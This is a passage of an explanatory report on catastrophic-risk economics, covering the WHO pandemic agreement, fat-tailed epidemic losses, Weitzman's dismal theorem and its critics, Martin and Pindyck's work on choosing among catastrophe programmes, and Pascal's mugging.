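WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

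Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and three more rounds will follow between January and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly in May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed.

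The dispute is mainly between rich and developing countries. Rich countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries could then share a virus and have no way to make the companies that profit from it share the benefits.

*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, summarises the terms for manufacturers already in the main text. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The annex still has to define which manufacturers count as participating. The United States, which says it left WHO in January 2026, is outside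 the negotiations, although many of the largest vaccine companies are American.

No one has published an estimate of the agreement's value like the one for vaccine factories, but the same model gives a rough idea of the stakes. In that model, finishing a vaccination campaign seven months sooner is worth $539 billion, or an average of about $18 billion a week. If faster sharing of pathogens saved one week, it would easily justify the cost of running the system. But it might save no time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020 without any treaty requiring it. The agreement is worth most if a government would otherwise withhold a sample, and the dispute over the annex suggests that some might.

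Reserving 20% of production for WHO could reduce the total harm without increasing the vaccine supply, because the first doses in any population do the most good. In the model, vaccinating the 13% of people at highest risk prevents about 40% of the harm that vaccines can prevent. Sending early doses to elderly people and nurses in poor countries would therefore probably save more lives than giving them to healthy young adults in rich ones.

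### The worst epidemics and engineered pathogens

Even with four centuries of data, the expected loss depends mostly on epidemics at the extreme end of the record. Under the parameters that Glennerster and colleagues published, more than half of the expected deaths come from epidemics at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. About a third come from the worst case the model allows, which would kill around 140 million people in a year and has a roughly 1 in 1,800 chance of occurring each year.

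The expected loss therefore depends heavily on the cap. Halving the cap lowers the loss from $712 billion to $494 billion a year, and removing it raises the loss to $1.5 trillion. Glennerster and colleagues chose their cap as a cautious assumption, and it cannot be checked against data. In a conference paper before the correction, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated a return time of less than 12,000 years. Four billion deaths every 12,000 years would average about 333,000 a year, more than the 240,000 from all epidemics in the capped model. The correction would reduce that average, but it would still come from a part of the curve with no observations.

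The same problem affects the estimated benefits of the vaccine programme. The model assumes that vaccines would prevent the same share of the harm even in a pandemic fifty times as intense as COVID-19. Vaccine factories need workers, electricity and deliveries, and a disease that deadly might interrupt all three.

The data cover natural epidemics, whose sizes depend on how diseases evolve and spread, but not engineered pathogens. Someone who designed a pathogen could make it more lethal or more contagious than any in the data, and could release it in many cities at once. Past epidemics also provide no basis for estimating how often anyone would try.

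Adding even a small risk of an engineered pandemic can change the total expected deaths. A pandemic that killed 800 million people and had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would add 80,000 expected deaths a year, a third of the total in the capped model. At 1 in 1,000, it would add 800,000, more than all natural epidemics combined. Choosing between those two probabilities requires the same kind of expert judgement as estimating the risk from AI.

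A higher risk would strengthen the case for preparing, but not necessarily for this programme, since an attacker could choose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against. Shulman and Thornley's package includes protective equipment and early detection, which depend less on knowing the pathogen in advance, but Glennerster and colleagues did not price them.

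## When the size of the loss has no clear upper limit

The running example assumes that a catastrophe would cost exactly $100 trillion. Nobody knows how large the loss would actually be, so an analyst has to average over many possible sizes. For some kinds of disaster, that average depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst includes. For example, Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of expected epidemic losses doubled when they removed the cap on intensity.

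### How a cap changes the average

Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1, and the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^(−*a*). This is a power law, the standard example of a fat tail. The exponent *a* determines how quickly large losses become rare. Losses above 1,000 are a hundred times rarer than losses above 100 if *a* is 2, but only about three times rarer if *a* is 0.5.

If every loss above some cap counts as equal to the cap, the average loss is

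1 + (cap^(1−*a*) − 1) / (1 − *a*)

or 1 + ln(cap) when *a* is exactly 1.

| Cap on the loss | Average when *a* = 2 | Average when *a* = 1 | Average when *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 10.2 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 14.8 | 1,999 |

When *a* is 2, an analyst can put the cap almost anywhere without changing the average much. When *a* is 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold raises the average about tenfold, even though half of all losses are below 4. With no cap, the average is infinite, as it is for any exponent of 1 or less. With a cap of 10,000, only one loss in a hundred reaches the cap, but those losses make up half the average. A record of twenty past disasters would have an 82% chance of containing none that large.

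In the running example, let the smallest loss be $1 trillion and *a* be 0.5. The institution breaks even if the expected loss is $20 trillion. With a cap of $100 trillion, the expected loss is $19 trillion, so the institution falls just short of breaking even. With a cap of $10 quadrillion, the expected loss is $199 trillion, and the institution is worth about ten times its cost. The probability of a catastrophe and the institution's effect on it are the same in both cases.

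### Deaths in epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) looked for this pattern in 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, because a few plagues killed far more people than the rest. They fitted a power law to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and found an exponent of 0.62. The curve that Marani and colleagues fitted to a different set of epidemics has an exponent of about 0.7.

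An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, but no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb cap deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. They stretch the scale of deaths so that 7.7 billion becomes infinity, fit the power law to the stretched numbers, and convert the result back. This gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. (Their published parameters seem to imply an even larger average, of about 57 million.) The historical average is therefore probably too low, because the worst possible epidemics haven't happened.

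The cap barely affects how well the curve fits the past. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, notes that stretching the scale changes the Black Death's toll, the largest, only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. But the cap has a large effect on the average. With an exponent of 0.62, halving the cap would lower the average by nearly a quarter.

Corral also doubts that the tail is a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the same data equally well and has a finite average. When Corral simulated epidemics from it, their statistics looked just like the historical ones. The historical list is also very incomplete, with only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. The exponent is uncertain too. Corral gets 0.34 by starting the power law at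 33,000 deaths, and the standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report is consistent with values from about 0.4 to 1.7.

Switching to the log-normal distribution makes the average death toll finite, but the cap still matters. With Corral's published parameters, the average toll is about 26 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Capping the toll at the world population lowers the average to about 14 million.

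### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Counting deaths at least provides a natural cap. It is harder to find one for the harm to people's lives when an economy or a climate collapses. In the 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman showed that the expected harm can be infinite even if nobody assumes a fat tail to begin with. The result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, rests on four main assumptions:

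1. There are two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption *C* is uncertain.
2. An extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *η* (eta) is relative risk aversion. Weitzman suggests that *η* is about 2. A unit is then worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have 1% of it left. Economists call this value marginal utility.
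3. People don't know how widely the growth of consumption can vary. They estimate its spread from a limited number of observations, and they start from a prior that rules out no spread, however large.
4. Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

Weitzman then asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. This amount is proportional to expected marginal utility, the average of *C*^(−*η*) over all possible outcomes.

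The third assumption makes the tail fat. If people knew the spread of a bell curve, they would put the chance of a result at least five standard deviations below the average at about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from ten observations, those ten may have varied less than usual. Averaging over all the spreads that could have produced the data turns the bell curve into a Student-*t* distribution, which puts the chance of the same result at about 1 in 3,700. Its tails follow a power law. More observations make them thinner, but they never become as thin as those of the bell curve.

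Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how little ordinary evidence reveals about the probability of extreme outcomes. His example is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A bell curve and a power law can both put the median at 3°C and the chance of more than 4.5°C at 15%. But the bell curve puts the chance of 6°C or more at 2%, while the power law puts it at 6%. For 10°C or more, the bell curve gives 7 in 10 million and the power law gives 1.4%, which is 20,000 times as high.

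Expected marginal utility is infinite because marginal utility rises faster than probability falls. If *η* is 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption worth a hundred times as much. Each further fall also lowers the probability, but by a smaller and smaller factor. Under the Student-*t* distribution from ten observations, eleven tenfold falls are about a third as likely as ten. The product of value and probability therefore grows without limit. With a known bell curve, probability would eventually fall faster than marginal utility rises, and expected marginal utility would be finite.

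To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a level of consumption below which people die. This floor depends on a parameter *λ* (lambda), which, like the value of a statistical life, measures how much consumption people would give up per unit of risk, in multiples of what they consume now. When *η* is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + *λ*) of today's consumption. Ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life put *λ* at about 100, which makes the floor about 1%. Weitzman thinks *λ* should be much higher here because it has to represent the value of civilisation, or even of all life on Earth. If *λ* is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%. As *λ* increases without limit, so does expected marginal utility.

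The choice of *λ* greatly affects how much people should pay. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If *η* is 2, the most people would pay to eliminate that risk is 0.005*λ* / (1 + 0.005*λ*) of their consumption.

| *λ* | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure, and the other two follow from the same formula. No experiment or market could show which row is right, because nobody has ever bought or sold protection for a whole civilisation.

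### Why the best amount can still be finite

Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, objected that an infinite value for the first unit set aside for the future does not mean people should give up everything. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) states their argument in general form. Once people have set aside a guaranteed reserve, future consumption can't fall below it, so the next unit has a finite value.

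Suppose future consumption will be either the same as today's or zero, and zero has a chance of 1 in 1,000. With *η* at 2 and no discounting, the first unit of reserve is infinitely valuable, but the best reserve is only 6.3% of today's consumption. If the chance is 1 in a million, the best reserve is 0.63%, so a risk a thousand times smaller still justifies a tenth of the spending. Karp also found that the best amount depends about as much on how people discount future wellbeing as on the probability of catastrophe. This contradicts Weitzman's suggestion that the tail can matter far more than the discount rate.

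Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can set aside a guaranteed reserve. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't rule it out, and most global risk institutions likewise reduce a risk without eliminating it. A well-protected food store comes fairly close to a guaranteed reserve, but a nuclear inspection agency only changes the odds of a war and sets nothing aside for survivors.

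### When spending only changes the odds

Millner therefore extends the theorem to policies that change the probabilities of different outcomes. The extension uses three numbers:

- *γ* (gamma) measures how steeply damage rises with temperature. At a very high level of warming *T*, consumption is proportional to *T*^(−*γ*).
- *g* measures how quickly extreme warming becomes improbable. The probability density of warming, meaning its probability per degree, is proportional to *T*^(−*g*).
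- *η* is relative risk aversion, as before, and is greater than 1.

At very high temperatures, the loss of utility is proportional to *T*^(*γ*(*η* − 1)). Multiplying this by the probability density gives *T*^(*γ*(*η* − 1) − *g*). Added up over all higher temperatures, this is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which means that

*g* > 1 + *γ*(*η* − 1)

Millner takes *γ* = 2 from DICE, a widely used model of the economics of climate change, and *g* = 2 from a simple model of climate feedbacks by Roe and Baker. The condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(*η* − 1), so *η* has to be below 1.5. With the common value *η* = 2, the right side is 3, and the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman later estimated *γ* at about 6.7, which would require *η* to be below 1.15.

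This is the same condition as an exponent above 1 in the simple power law. When warming has these tails, the loss of utility follows a power law with exponent (*g* − 1) / (*γ*(*η* − 1)). If *g* and *γ* are both 2, the exponent is 2 when relative risk aversion is 1.25, and 0.5 when it is 2. Two officials could therefore agree completely about the climate and the economic damage, but the cap would be decisive only for the more risk-averse one.

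Spending may also raise *g* by making extreme warming less likely. If some level of spending raises *g* enough to satisfy the condition, the best amount to spend is at least that much. If no level does, Millner's model has no best amount short of spending everything.

The loss can be unlimited even if warming has a physical limit. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner adds that oceans heat up slowly, which limits the warming possible by any given date. But in the usual damage formulas, people still consume something when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption actually falls to zero at some lower temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite for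 anyone with *η* of 1 or more.

### Objections to the utility function

Nordhaus also argues that the theorem's utility function leads to absurd choices. For example, Weitzman's assumptions imply that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is very expensive. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

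Nordhaus uses building rules near an earthquake fault to distinguish two ways in which a tail can matter. A planner might first prepare for earthquakes that happen once a century, then once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. In the milder case, the required distance from the fault increases but eventually levels off. In the dismal theorem's case, it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and so on, so there is no best rule.

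Nordhaus tested which case is more realistic by looking at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 4. Nordhaus calculates that even with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, twice the value Weitzman suggests. The exponent was about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, though very few countries have had a fall that large.

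This is useful evidence about national disasters, but it may be a poor guide to worldwide ones. When one country's economy collapses, other countries can send food and take in refugees. A global catastrophe could remove that help, and the data contain no such event.

Weitzman (2009) responds to an earlier version of these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He notes that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in climate models. If its behaviour near zero is unacceptable, the results of those models may also depend on an unreliable assumption. Weitzman agrees that analysts can easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on exactly how they do it. In the 2011 article, he calls the infinity "a side show" and says the real problem is that the results are not robust.

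That article also argues that a policymaker who can't decide between a fat tail and a thin one should lean towards the fat one, because it dominates the average. Under the simple power law with a cap of 10,000, the average loss is 2 if *a* is 2 (a thin tail) and 199 if *a* is 0.5 (a fat one). Someone who considers both equally likely should expect a loss of about 100, which is fifty times the thin-tailed figure but only half the fat-tailed one.

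Millner rejects most of the other criticisms of the theorem but thinks the objection to the utility function is sound. One alternative adds a constant *ν* (nu) to a multiple of consumption before calculating utility, so that having nothing is no longer infinitely bad. In Millner's example, where *η* is 4, raising *ν* from 0.001 to 1 lowers expected marginal utility by a factor of about 100 million. Raising *ν* further hardly changes it. Millner therefore suggests values above 1 could be a good choice when risks have fat tails.

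The drawback of this stability is that, when *ν* is 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone with today's average consumption. Most people would surely think that food matters more than that to the starving. When *ν* is 0.001, the unit is worth about 4 billion times as much, which seems far too high. There may be a reasonable value between the two, but the answer is still sensitive to the choice of *ν* in that range. Pindyck tried limiting marginal utility itself instead. Millner reports that, depending on where the limit is, people may even prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one.

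Surveys of what individuals would pay might not settle the matter either. Millner shows that if people differ in how much they fear risk, total social welfare can be infinitely bad in a catastrophe even when the loss to each person is finite. A few extremely cautious people can dominate the total. A government would then have to decide how much weight to give them.

Weitzman's formula also omits population size. It assumes that everyone survives when consumption falls to near zero, though most people would die. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which multiplies the number of people by the amount by which their average wellbeing exceeds a chosen critical level. Extinction reduces this total to zero, so the loss is finite if the population is finite, but its size depends on the critical level. If average wellbeing is 10, raising the critical level from 1 to 5 cuts the loss from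 extinction by 44%. Whether value itself has an upper limit is a further question in ethics.

### Setting an institution's budget

An analyst who wants a finite budget has to set a limit on deaths, lost consumption or how bad ruin can be. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, argues that this decision is partly ethical. The analyst has to decide whether a civilisation is worth more than the sum of the lives in it, and whether the way people respond to ordinary risks of death is a fair guide to the value of either.

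Frank describes a calculation by the economist Dietz that caps the loss at 99% of consumption. Its average estimate of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide is between $224 and $445, depending on emissions, discounting and risk aversion. A US government estimate from the same climate model was about $43, but it used a higher discount rate, so the figures are not directly comparable. Frank thinks economists who advise governments have a duty to be open about this kind of uncertainty, and that leaving out catastrophes can mislead those governments.

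An analyst could show the budget for the running example under several caps. The table again assumes a smallest loss of $1 trillion and an institution that cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Only the cap changes, although in a full calculation a higher value per life would also raise the smaller losses.

| Largest loss counted | Most worth paying each year if *a* = 2 | Most worth paying each year if *a* = 0.5 |
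|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $0.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $10.4 quadrillion (8 billion deaths at $1.3 million each) | $0.2 billion | $20 billion |
| $114 quadrillion (8 billion deaths at $14.2 million each) | $0.2 billion | $67 billion |
| $1.14 quintillion (ten times as much, to include future generations) | $0.2 billion | $213 billion |

If *a* is 2, the institution isn't worth its $2 billion under any of these caps, so the decision doesn't depend on how we value civilisation. If *a* is 0.5, the institution is worth the money once the calculation includes the deaths of everyone alive, even at the lower value per life, so a government could approve it without deciding how much future generations count. A programme with the same effect that cost $50 billion a year would be harder to judge, because it would be worth the money at $14.2 million per life but not at $1.3 million.

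The cap matters much less if the institution can't prevent the worst catastrophes. When *a* is 0.5, 90% of catastrophes cost less than $100 trillion, but with a cap of $10 quadrillion, these smaller catastrophes account for under 5% of the expected loss. An institution that prevented a tenth of them and none of the larger ones would be worth only $0.9 billion a year, however high the cap. Before using a high cap to justify a large budget, a government should ask for evidence that the institution would still work in an extreme catastrophe.

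The same cap has to apply to any catastrophe the institution might cause. Weitzman says the dangers of proposed solutions, such as the escape of buried carbon dioxide, can also have fat tails. Suppose the institution in the running example could cause catastrophes with the same range of sizes as those it prevents. If the yearly probability of its causing one were above 0.01%, raising the cap would strengthen the case against it.

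## Choosing among several catastrophes with one budget

The calculations so far have mostly treated each danger as if it were the only one. But a government has to decide about pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and AI at the same time, and it pays for every defence out of the same national income. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that the ordinary rule of funding every programme whose benefit exceeds its cost can fail when the programmes are large, even if the catastrophes are unrelated.

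### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later one. Without catastrophes, consumption would be 1 at both dates. Two catastrophes will strike in between unless they are averted, and each would halve later consumption. Relative risk aversion is 2, so utility at each date is −1 divided by consumption, and welfare is the sum of the two utilities. If people avert neither catastrophe, later consumption is 1/4 and welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

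Suppose people can avert one catastrophe by giving up a share *w* of consumption at both dates. Their welfare is then −3 / (1 − *w*), which equals −5 when *w* is 40%, so they are willing to pay 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe. If they avert both, their welfare is −2 / (1 − *w*), which equals −5 when *w* is 60%, so they are willing to pay 60% to avert both.

If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, people do best by averting exactly one, even though the two programmes pass the ordinary test both separately and together. Each is worth 40% of consumption, which is more than its cost. The pair is worth 60% and costs 58%, because Martin and Pindyck assume that the second programme takes 35% of what the first one leaves.

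| Choice | Consumption today | Later consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Part of the explanation is background risk, the risk from dangers other than the one a programme addresses. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would pay 33% of consumption to avert it. The threat of another raises this to 40%, because people expect to be poorer later and would miss each lost unit of consumption more. Averting one catastrophe removes that background risk, so averting the other is then worth only 33%, less than its 35% cost.

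People who have already given up 40% of their consumption also feel a further cut more sharply, so they would give up 60% to avert both catastrophes, rather than 80%. Martin and Pindyck's assumption that each programme takes a share of the remaining consumption softens this effect. If each programme instead took 35% of the original consumption, paying for both would leave people with 30% of it and a welfare of −6.67, much worse than doing nothing.

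Background risk has this effect only if relative risk aversion is above 1. Poorer people value each unit of consumption more, but they also have fewer units to lose. When relative risk aversion is exactly 1, these two effects cancel out and the ordinary rule works for programmes of any size. The rule also works if both catastrophes and programmes change the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, though Martin and Pindyck consider this a less reasonable way to describe costs.

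### A rule for longer lists

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur, and each one permanently lowers consumption. Every programme has a willingness to pay *w* and a cost *τ* (tau), both measured as permanent shares of consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert these into a benefit *B* and a cost *K* in terms of utility:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1

*K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

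where *η* is relative risk aversion. The best set of programmes is the one with the highest score on

(1 + the sum of all the *B*s) / (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

Funding no programmes gives a score of 1. When several are funded, their benefits are added but their costs are multiplied, so a long list of programmes can be a poor use of the budget even if each one looks good by itself.

It can also be a mistake to start with the best programme and work down the list. Suppose *η* is 2 and there are three dangers. Averting the large one is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting each of the two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%.

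| Dangers averted | Score |
|---|---|
| One small | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| The large one and one small | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both small ones | 1.41 |

A government that started with the best single programme would avert the large danger, then avert one of the small ones and stop. It would miss the best choice, which is to accept the large danger and avert both small ones. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), an earlier draft of the paper, adds that averting all three would be best if every cost and benefit were small enough.

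In general, an analyst has to compare every possible combination of dangers to avert. Seven dangers have only 128 combinations, which a computer can check instantly, but someone still has to estimate the cost and benefit of averting each danger.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck tried the method on seven dangers, using numbers they call rough. The last two columns of the table give the willingness to pay to avert each danger while the other six remain, and whether the best set of programmes includes one to avert it.

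| Danger | Events per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost to avert | Willingness to pay if *η* = 2 | Willingness to pay if *η* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, accept |
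| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, accept |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

Willingness to pay exceeds cost in every row, so averting all seven would pass the ordinary rule. In the model, it is best to avert five when *η* is 2 and four when *η* is 4. Climate catastrophe and bioterrorism swap places because a higher *η* gives much more weight to rare, severe losses than to frequent, mild ones.

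Many of the inputs are guesses. The rate for nuclear terrorism is roughly the average of two very different estimates of the chance of an attack over ten years, one of about 50% and one of 5%. Martin and Pindyck found no estimates of what it would cost to prevent a major pandemic, and assumed 2% of GDP. The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes describe an average country, while those for pandemics and climate describe the world, so the list doesn't match the risks facing any single government.

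The ordinary rule also does less harm here than the difference between the lists suggests. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, when *η* is 2, averting the best set of five dangers is as good as a permanent 28% rise in consumption, compared with 27% for averting all seven. When *η* is 4, the figures are 51% for the best set of four and 48% for all seven. Funding too many programmes wastes a noticeable amount of money, but it is a far smaller mistake than funding none.

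### Adding deaths to lost consumption

The 2015 paper accounted for deaths by treating a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model deaths directly. They consider pandemics, which kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged, and economic contractions, which lower consumption but kill nobody.

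They set the value of a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption, near the middle of published estimates. When *η* is 2, a death is as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. The main results use an *η* of 3.

| | Lower-risk case | Higher-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics per year (average share of people killed) | 0.02 (4%) | 0.04 (4%) |
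| Contractions per year (average loss) | 0.08 (12%) | 0.29 (5%) |
| Willingness to pay to avert pandemics | 10% | 18% |
| Willingness to pay to avert contractions | 23% | 31% |
| Willingness to pay to avert both | 29% | 38% |

These results depend heavily on background risk. Without the threat of economic contractions, people would pay about a third less to avert pandemics.

The value assigned to a life matters even more. Reducing it from seven to three times lifetime consumption roughly halves willingness to pay to avert pandemics. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that seven is probably too high when a catastrophe threatens many people at once, because the lives of all Americans would then be worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next forty years.

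The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds once the model includes deaths, so an analyst has to calculate welfare separately for each combination of programmes. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), an earlier draft, did this for a deadly virus and nuclear terrorism, assuming that each would cost 5% of consumption to avert. Averting both was usually best. But when *η* was 4, it was best to avert nuclear terrorism alone if a life was valued at only three times lifetime consumption, and the virus alone if the population was assumed not to grow.

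### When the result matters

The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) introduces Martin and Pindyck's result using the examples of pandemic research at $40 million a year, a $500 million asteroid telescope and a $2 billion programme to protect power grids. The examples are poor because programmes this small hardly affect one another.

The running example's institution costs $2 billion a year, or about 0.002% of world output, and provides $10 billion in benefits. In Martin and Pindyck's model, each programme a government funds raises the standard the next one has to meet. If *η* is 2 and the world had already paid for a hundred such institutions, the next would have to be worth about 1.009 times its cost instead of just its cost, a difference that would almost never change a decision.

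Large background risks can still raise the value of a small institution. With Martin and Pindyck's inputs, the seven dangers together make any small cut in another risk worth about 1.5 times as much when *η* is 2, and more than five times as much when it is 4. An ordinary calculation omits this effect, so it probably understates the institution's benefit while the large dangers remain.

The interaction matters when programmes cost several percent of output, or when many cost around 1% each. Martin and Pindyck imagine a long list of identical dangers. Averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. A society following the ordinary rule would avert all of them, however many there were, but under the model it would avert only 17 if *η* is 2 and six if *η* is 4.

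The shares of GDP that Jones calculated for AI safety are large enough that spending them would interfere with other programmes. A rule that slowed AI enough to cost a few percent of output would also interfere. Most proposals for global risk institutions are far smaller. Martin and Pindyck's figure for pandemics, 2% of GDP, would be more than $2 trillion a year worldwide. That is about seventy times the $31 billion that the World Bank and WHO estimated for preparedness, although the $31 billion would not eliminate the risk.

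A fixed budget can force a choice even among small institutions, but for a simpler reason. Suppose a ministry has $4 billion a year. It could fund one institution that costs $4 billion and provides $12 billion in benefits, or two that cost $2 billion each and provide $8 billion each. It should fund the two, because together they provide $16 billion in benefits for the same money. If all three are worth more than they cost, the ministry also has a good case for a larger budget.

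### One institution that lowers several risks

Some institutions protect against more than one danger. A network that detects new pathogens can warn of a natural epidemic, a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack, and a food reserve could help after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. An analyst should add up each institution's benefits across all the dangers it protects against but count its cost only once.

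Suppose an institution costs $2 billion a year and removes 1% of each of three separate risks. Each catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.1% and would cost $100 trillion, so the reduction in each risk is worth $1 billion a year. If three ministries each considered only one of the risks, all three would reject the institution, even though its total benefit is $3 billion a year.

Martin and Pindyck's framework can handle a programme that averts several dangers by treating them as a single danger. Bioterrorism is one of the seven dangers they list. When *η* is 4, averting it isn't worth its 3% cost, because once the government averts the four dangers in the best set, also averting bioterrorism is worth about 1.9% of the remaining consumption. But if inspectors who look for nuclear material could also prevent biological attacks for less than that, it would be worth paying them to do both.

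The framework also covers institutions that only reduce a risk. Halving a risk is worth more than half as much as eliminating it, because the part that remains acts as background risk. For the major pandemic in the list of seven, when *η* is 2, halving the risk is worth 8.6% of consumption and eliminating it is worth 15.9%. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) extends the framework to efforts that build up gradually, which is closer to how most institutions work.

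Adding benefits across dangers can lead to double counting. If an estimate of pandemic risk includes engineered pathogens and a separate estimate covers biological attacks, an analyst who adds the two will count some deaths twice. The dangers therefore need definitions that don't overlap.

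## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Expected value depends only on the product of the probability and the stakes, so it stays the same however small the probability gets, as long as the stakes grow in proportion. The institution in the running example has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of preventing a $100 trillion loss, which is worth $10 billion. A 1-in-100-million chance of preventing a $1 quintillion loss is also worth $10 billion, and so is a 1-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a loss 10,000 times larger still. The calculation is equally valid in all three cases, but most people would be much less willing to pay in the last one.

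### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), presents this problem as a story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will do so at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal still refuses, because he finds this promise much less credible than the promise of 100 livres.

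The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers happy days of life instead. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal can't find a flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

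Pascal's answer about the 20,000 livres suggests a way to resist the mugger. If the probability that the mugger keeps a promise falls faster than the promised amount grows, bigger promises have lower expected value. But Pascal would have to be certain that the probability keeps falling that fast. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that if Pascal gives any fixed probability above zero to the mugger being able and willing to deliver whatever he promises, a large enough promise will always make the deal worth accepting.

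### The number of possible future people

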